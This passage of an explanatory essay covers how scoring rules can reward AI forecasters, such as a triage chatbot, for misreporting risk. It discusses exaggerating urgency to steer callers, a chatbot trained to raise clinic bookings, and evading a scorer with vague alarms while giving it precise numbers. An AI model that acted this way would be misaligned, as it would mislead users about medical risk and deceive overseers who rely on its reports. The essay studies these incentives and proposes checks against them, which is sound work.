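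They also limit how large the gap can be. Under the Brier score, the gap is at most the strength of the influence multiplied by the forecast's distance from 50%. In the nurse's case, each extra point in the forecast lowers the risk by half a point, so the limit for a forecast of 22.5% is 0.5 × 27.5, or 13.75 points, which equals the gap in the table. Forecasts of rare harms are far from 50%, so they allow the most misreporting.

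For yes-or-no events, a scorer who knows the maximum strength of the influence can choose a rule that makes the gap as small as desired, but the stakes then become very uneven. To keep the nurse's error within one point, an exponential rule of the kind Oesterheld and colleagues use would have to penalize a small misreport near 60% about 150 times as heavily as one near 50%. They prove that every rule with this property has stakes that vary exponentially, and warn that a model trained on one might predict much worse at some probabilities than at others.

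With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities arbitrarily small. This limit applies to urgency forecasts that distinguish between harm today, harm later this week and no harm. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the gap averaged 0.10, measured as a straight-line distance.

Honest forecasts can also do damage. In an example from the same paper, a newspaper's AI forecasts the chance of a bank run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each match the chance of a run once readers had reacted. The expected Brier penalty is 0.09 for both 10% and 90%, so the score gives the AI no reason to prefer the 10% forecast, even though the bank would probably survive it.

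### Fines for misreporting

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds an auditor who may catch a misreport and fine the forecaster. In this model, an honest forecast is the probability of the event before the forecast influences it.

Chan considers two ways a forecast can influence the event it predicts. In the first, a higher stated probability makes the event more likely, as when a forecast of inflation makes people rush to buy. The forecaster then scores best by understating probabilities below 50% and overstating those above it. In the second, a confident forecast makes the result less certain, as when supporters of an expected winner don't bother to vote. This reverses the bias, so a scorer can't correct for it without knowing how people respond to the forecast.

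Fines reduce the bias but don't remove it. With the first kind of influence, the Brier score and a fine that grows with the square of the misreport, the best forecast is

p + α(2p − 1)/(2 − 4α + k),

where p is the honest forecast, α is the strength of the influence and k is the strength of the fine. If p is 30% and α is 0.2, the best forecast is 23.3% with no fine, 27.5% when k is 2, and 29.3% when k is 10. Chan proves that under either kind of influence no fine makes honesty exactly the best policy with a strictly proper rule, unless p is 0, 50% or 100%.

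Chan proposes paying the forecaster a flat fee, so that only the fine depends on what she says. This works only if auditors are more likely to catch larger misreports, so they need some knowledge of the true probability. Chan also finds it unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm. A developer could subtract a penalty from a training reward, but would still need an independent estimate of the risk to know when to apply it.

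### False claims about the action nobody takes

Giving a separate probability for each action solves the problem of forecasts that have no correct value. It doesn't make honesty pay.

Suppose a caller's risk is 2% if she waits and 0.5% if she goes to hospital, and she will go only if she believes that going lowers her risk by at least 5 percentage points. If the nurse is honest, the caller waits, and the nurse's expected Brier penalty is 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.020. If the nurse says "20% if you wait, 0.5% if you act now", the caller goes and the expected penalty falls to about 0.005. The false 20% is never scored because the caller doesn't wait, so the nurse gets a better expected score by exaggerating the urgency, even though the Brier score is a proper scoring rule.

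Othman and Sandholm identified this problem in 2010. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) illustrates it with a company choosing between solar and wind power. A market pays experts for improving its forecasts, which currently give solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind two-fifths. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one-third. If she says so, the company chooses wind and she earns nothing, because she hasn't changed the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and she can expect to be paid for correcting the solar forecast.

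Boeken and colleagues prove that switching to another ordinary scoring rule doesn't help. Their impossibility theorem holds even when the forecast affects the outcome only through the recorded action, which is the most favourable case for separate probabilities. It covers any rule under which a slightly wrong forecast of an easily predicted outcome can score better than a correct forecast of a less predictable one. In the proof, honest forecasts lead people to choose the action whose results are hard to predict, while a false forecast leads them to the more predictable action. Not everyone responds to forecasts that way, but a scorer who doesn't know how people will respond can't rely on such a rule.

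### Four remedies and their costs

Boeken and colleagues offer two ways around the theorem. One is to pay the forecaster according to the decision-maker's outcome. Suppose harm to a caller counts as a loss of 100 points and the trip as a loss of 5. If her chance of harm is 2% when she waits and 0.5% when she goes, she loses 2 points on average by waiting and 5.5 by going. A nurse whose pay falls by the same amounts has no reason to frighten her into going. Oesterheld and Conitzer showed in 2020 that honest forecasts do best under this rule when people take the action that the forecast favours.

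However, an inaccurate forecast can earn the nurse as much as an accurate one. If the true risk is 20% for waiting and 5% for going in, a nurse who says "90% if you wait" sends the caller on the same trip and gets the same pay. Boeken and colleagues add a bonus for accuracy about the action taken, small enough that the nurse never gains by changing the caller's choice to earn it. Because the caller goes in, the bonus gives the nurse a reason to report the 5% accurately but not the 20%. The scorer also has to know how much each caller minds the trip and the harm, and the smallest difference between the two options. That is hard for a chatbot with millions of users, and when decisions are close, the bonus has to be tiny.

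Their other solution is to remove the unavoidable uncertainty from the penalty, leaving only the misreport. In the first table, the exaggerated forecast would then have an expected penalty of 0.019 and the honest one would have none. The scorer estimates this from a group of cases with the same forecast and the same action:

(observed rate − forecast)² − observed rate × (1 − observed rate)/(n − 1),

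where n is the number of cases. If 100 callers go to hospital after hearing "5% if you act now" and 8 come to harm, the result is 0.0009 − 0.0007, or about 0.0002. The scorer needs at least two comparable cases for every action, and far more for a stable figure. A nurse who falsely says "20% if you wait" no longer gains, but if everyone goes she doesn't lose anything either.

Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is strictly the best policy for every action only if the decision maker sometimes chooses each action at random, whatever the forecasts say. The scorer divides each penalty by the probability of choosing the action taken. If 1% of callers are picked at random to wait, the nurse's false forecast of 20% raises her expected weighted penalty from 0.025 to 0.057. But among 1,000 callers who do have a 20% risk, ten would have to wait, and one or two more people would come to harm as a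 result. This randomisation would have to continue for as long as the reward did, unlike a trial that withholds warnings to estimate a risk. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) proposes scoring forecasts against proxies instead of observed outcomes, so that the decision maker never has to take an action that looks worse.

Chen and colleagues propose instead asking one expert for only a recommendation and rewarding her according to its result. This method needs no randomisation and works for anyone who wants the best average outcome. It suits advice such as "go now", but it gives the scorer no probability to check.

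These methods mostly assume that the adviser gains nothing else from the decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) studies an expert who prefers one of the options and so has a reason to misreport. It designs scoring rules to offset that preference. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) notes that proper scoring rules lead to truthful reports when there are no competing incentives. A model that its developer also trains to bring users back, or to fill appointments, would have a competing incentive.

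### Training on events that have already happened

Recent work on training language models to forecast avoids most of these problems by using past events, which a new forecast can't change. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used 10,000 real and 90,000 synthetic questions. Its best system combined seven runs of a model and had a Brier score of 0.190.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, generated yes-or-no questions about the days or weeks after a chosen date. A model that saw only news articles from before that date made four forecasts for each question. A separate model, which could read later news but not the forecasts, determined the outcomes. Training made a forecast more likely if its logarithmic score was better than the average of the four. The events had all happened after the forecasting model's knowledge cutoff but before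 training began, so nobody had to wait for them.

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) compared five proper scoring rules as rewards on questions with horizons of 7 to 90 days. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let a model search for its own evidence and forecast each event on several dates, so that one outcome could be used to score several forecasts. This produced 3,965 forecasting tasks from 1,028 events.

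| Study | Model | Test questions | Brier before | Brier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Future-as-Label* | Qwen3-32B | 293 from the forecasting site Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.179 |
| *Future-as-Label* | Qwen3-32B | 500 generated from news | 0.243 | 0.198 |
| *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Brier reward | GPT-OSS-120B | 965 generated from news | 0.186 | 0.165 |
| *AlphaBet* | GLM-4.5-Air | 230 events from Forecast-Dojo | 0.731 | 0.626 |
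| *AlphaBet* | GLM-4.5-Air | FutureX benchmark | 0.612 | 0.528 |

The *AlphaBet* scores are on a different scale because they add up the errors over all possible outcomes. A forecast that gave every outcome the same probability would score 0.771 on Forecast-Dojo.

The gains are real but started from a low base, since the untrained Qwen model barely beat the Brier score of 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%. Training also cut the model's average calibration error on the Metaculus questions from 0.217 to 0.104. Some of the researchers on the first two studies in the table work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose tools generated the data, so independent replication would be valuable.

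Which rule the model was trained on mattered less than whether it was trained at all. Of the five rules, Beta(2,8) is the most relevant to urgency, because it gives the most weight to action thresholds around 12.5%. The model trained on it had a Brier score of 0.168 and a calibration error of 0.045, while the model trained on the Brier score had a Brier score of 0.165 and a calibration error of 0.057. These differences may be due to chance, since the main comparison used one training run per rule.

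Many systems divide each reward by the spread of rewards among the forecasts for the same question, which can undo the benefit of a proper scoring rule. Ye and colleagues show that this changes the probability the model learns to report, because the spread depends on which outcome occurred. Among forecasts close to 10%, the Brier penalty varies about nine times as much when the harm occurs as when it doesn't. Dividing by the spread therefore makes the model learn less from each harm, and pushes a correct forecast of 10% towards about 1%. In their experiments, the division made the probability scores worse but hardly changed how often the model's top choice was right, so a developer who checked only accuracy would miss the problem.

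This may be one reason why trained forecasters become overconfident. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that long training on outcomes can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%, and suggests stopping training early. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, add that rewarding a model for a single outcome can teach it to rationalise that outcome.

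### What training on urgency would require

A developer could apply the same method to archived calls or triage notes, showing the model only what the adviser knew at the time. The *AlphaBet* design would suit cases that develop over hours, since one patient's outcome could score forecasts made at noon, 2 p.m. and 6 p.m. But it wouldn't provide more harms to learn from. In the comparison of scoring rules, about 27% of the 7,076 training questions had the answer "yes", or roughly 1,900 events. With a 0.1% harm rate, the same number of cases would contain about seven. That study and *Future-as-Label* also treated any probability below 0.1% as 0.1%, so their training couldn't teach a model to tell a one-in-a-thousand risk from a one-in-a-million risk.

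Medical archives mostly record outcomes for patients who were treated. The developer would therefore need to ask the system for separate probabilities of the outcome if the patient waits and if the patient is treated, and estimate the risk of waiting from patients who were treated late or not at all.

Using live outcomes would bring back the incentive to steer callers. If a developer rewarded each response by what happened to the caller who read it, training would favour responses that led to predictable outcomes, whether or not anyone intended this. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the incentive disappears if each round of training treats the observed outcomes as fixed. In the nurse's example, a forecast of 20% leads to a 10% harm rate, so the next forecast is 10%. That forecast leads to a 15% harm rate, the next to 12.5%, and the forecasts settle at 13.3%. That final forecast is honest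 by their definition, but it is lower than the 20% risk of staying at home. Turtel and colleagues did not test live feedback.

Finally, the reward would have to cover the advice. In the comparison of scoring rules, the reward depended only on the final probability and the outcome, so a model could attach alarming advice to an accurate forecast of 2% without losing any reward.

### What a poor score leaves open

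Three advisers could have identical outcome records but different reasons for warning too readily. Suppose each sends 1,000 callers to hospital, the callers' average risk without action is 2%, and the agreed threshold for action is 5%. The first adviser thought the risk was 8%. The second knew it was 2% but considers a missed emergency 99 times as bad as a false alarm, which makes her own threshold 1%. The third is a chatbot whose stated estimates were also 2%, but its developer had trained it to increase bookings at a clinic.

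A scorer could test whether urgent advice reflects an honest overestimate by comparing it with the model's stated probability. Readers who see only the advice could estimate the probability of harm, and the scorer could prompt the model for its own estimate in a separate conversation, several times because answers vary. If readers infer 30% and the model gives 2%, an honest overestimate can't fully explain the urgency, but the gap doesn't show whether the advice was worded out of caution or to pressure the reader.

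The pattern across cases can help show whether an adviser's urgency reflects the risk. A cautious adviser with a 1% threshold for urgency should still reassure callers whose risk is 0.2%. If the wording is equally alarming at 0.2%, 2% and 40%, the adviser isn't adjusting it to the risk.

Another check is to change details unrelated to the harm. Ramaswamy and colleagues similarly varied patients' race and sex in their test of ChatGPT Health. To look for pressure, a tester could vary what the speaker stands to gain, for example by changing whether the chatbot's operator owns the recommended clinic. In a hypothetical test of 200 cases, each in two versions, the advice is the same in 162 pairs. "Go now" appears only in the version where the operator owns the clinic in 34 pairs, and only in the other version in 4. If ownership had no effect, a split as uneven as 34 to 4 would occur less than once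 in a million tests.

This check doesn't need outcomes, so it works even for very rare harms. But the tester has to choose the details carefully, because age and sex can change the risk of a heart attack, and a frightened tone may be a symptom. A model that exaggerates every case equally will also pass.

| Cause of excess urgency | Wording against stated probability | Changing irrelevant details |
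|---|---|---|
| Mistaken estimate | They agree, and both are too high | Usually no change |
| Caution about misses | Wording is stronger, but still follows the risk | No change |
| Pressure on the user | Wording is stronger, unless the number is inflated too | Urgency may rise with the speaker's gain |

Even the last row is only evidence about behaviour. A model might have copied its alarming style from advertisements in its training data rather than learned it by being rewarded for bookings. Its users would receive the same unwarranted advice either way.

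### Claims too vague to score

An adviser can also protect her score with vague alarms, such as "This could become serious, so don't leave it too long," if the scorer leaves them out. Suppose half of her callers have a 1% risk and half have a 30% risk. Honest forecasts for everyone would give her an average Brier penalty of 0.110. If she gives numbers only to the 1% group and vague warnings to the 30% group, her average falls to 0.010.

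The scorer can prevent this by fixing the harm and the window in advance and requiring a number for every case. An adviser who knows nothing about a case can still give the base rate. Turtel and colleagues gave any answer without a readable probability a reward no better than the worst valid forecast would get, and each trained model left the probability out at most 0.27% of the time. A milder penalty might be enough. Under the Brier score, an honest forecaster whose forecast can't affect the outcome never expects a penalty above 0.25, so a slightly larger penalty for a missing number would remove the advantage of leaving it out.

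They also excluded questions whose outcome was ambiguous. This was harmless because the model didn't write the questions. But when the adviser chooses what to claim, excluding ambiguous claims rewards her for making more of them.

A claim can be precise without testing whether a recommendation was urgent. "You will probably need treatment within a year" may be true of most people with a bad knee, but it doesn't indicate whether they need care tonight. "Complications" covers everything from a rash to death. But conditional advice such as "go in if the pain spreads to your arm" can be the best available, and a scorer can grade it if someone records whether the pain spread.

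Requiring numerical forecasts doesn't keep a model honest if it gives precise forecasts to the scorer and vague alarms to users, so the scorer also has to grade the text that users see. Before any outcome is known, readers could try to restate each warning as a harm, a time window and a probability, and the scorer could count the warnings they couldn't restate. The scorer should report that count with the score, because a model that does well on the 30% of its warnings that readers could restate may have exaggerated the other 70%.
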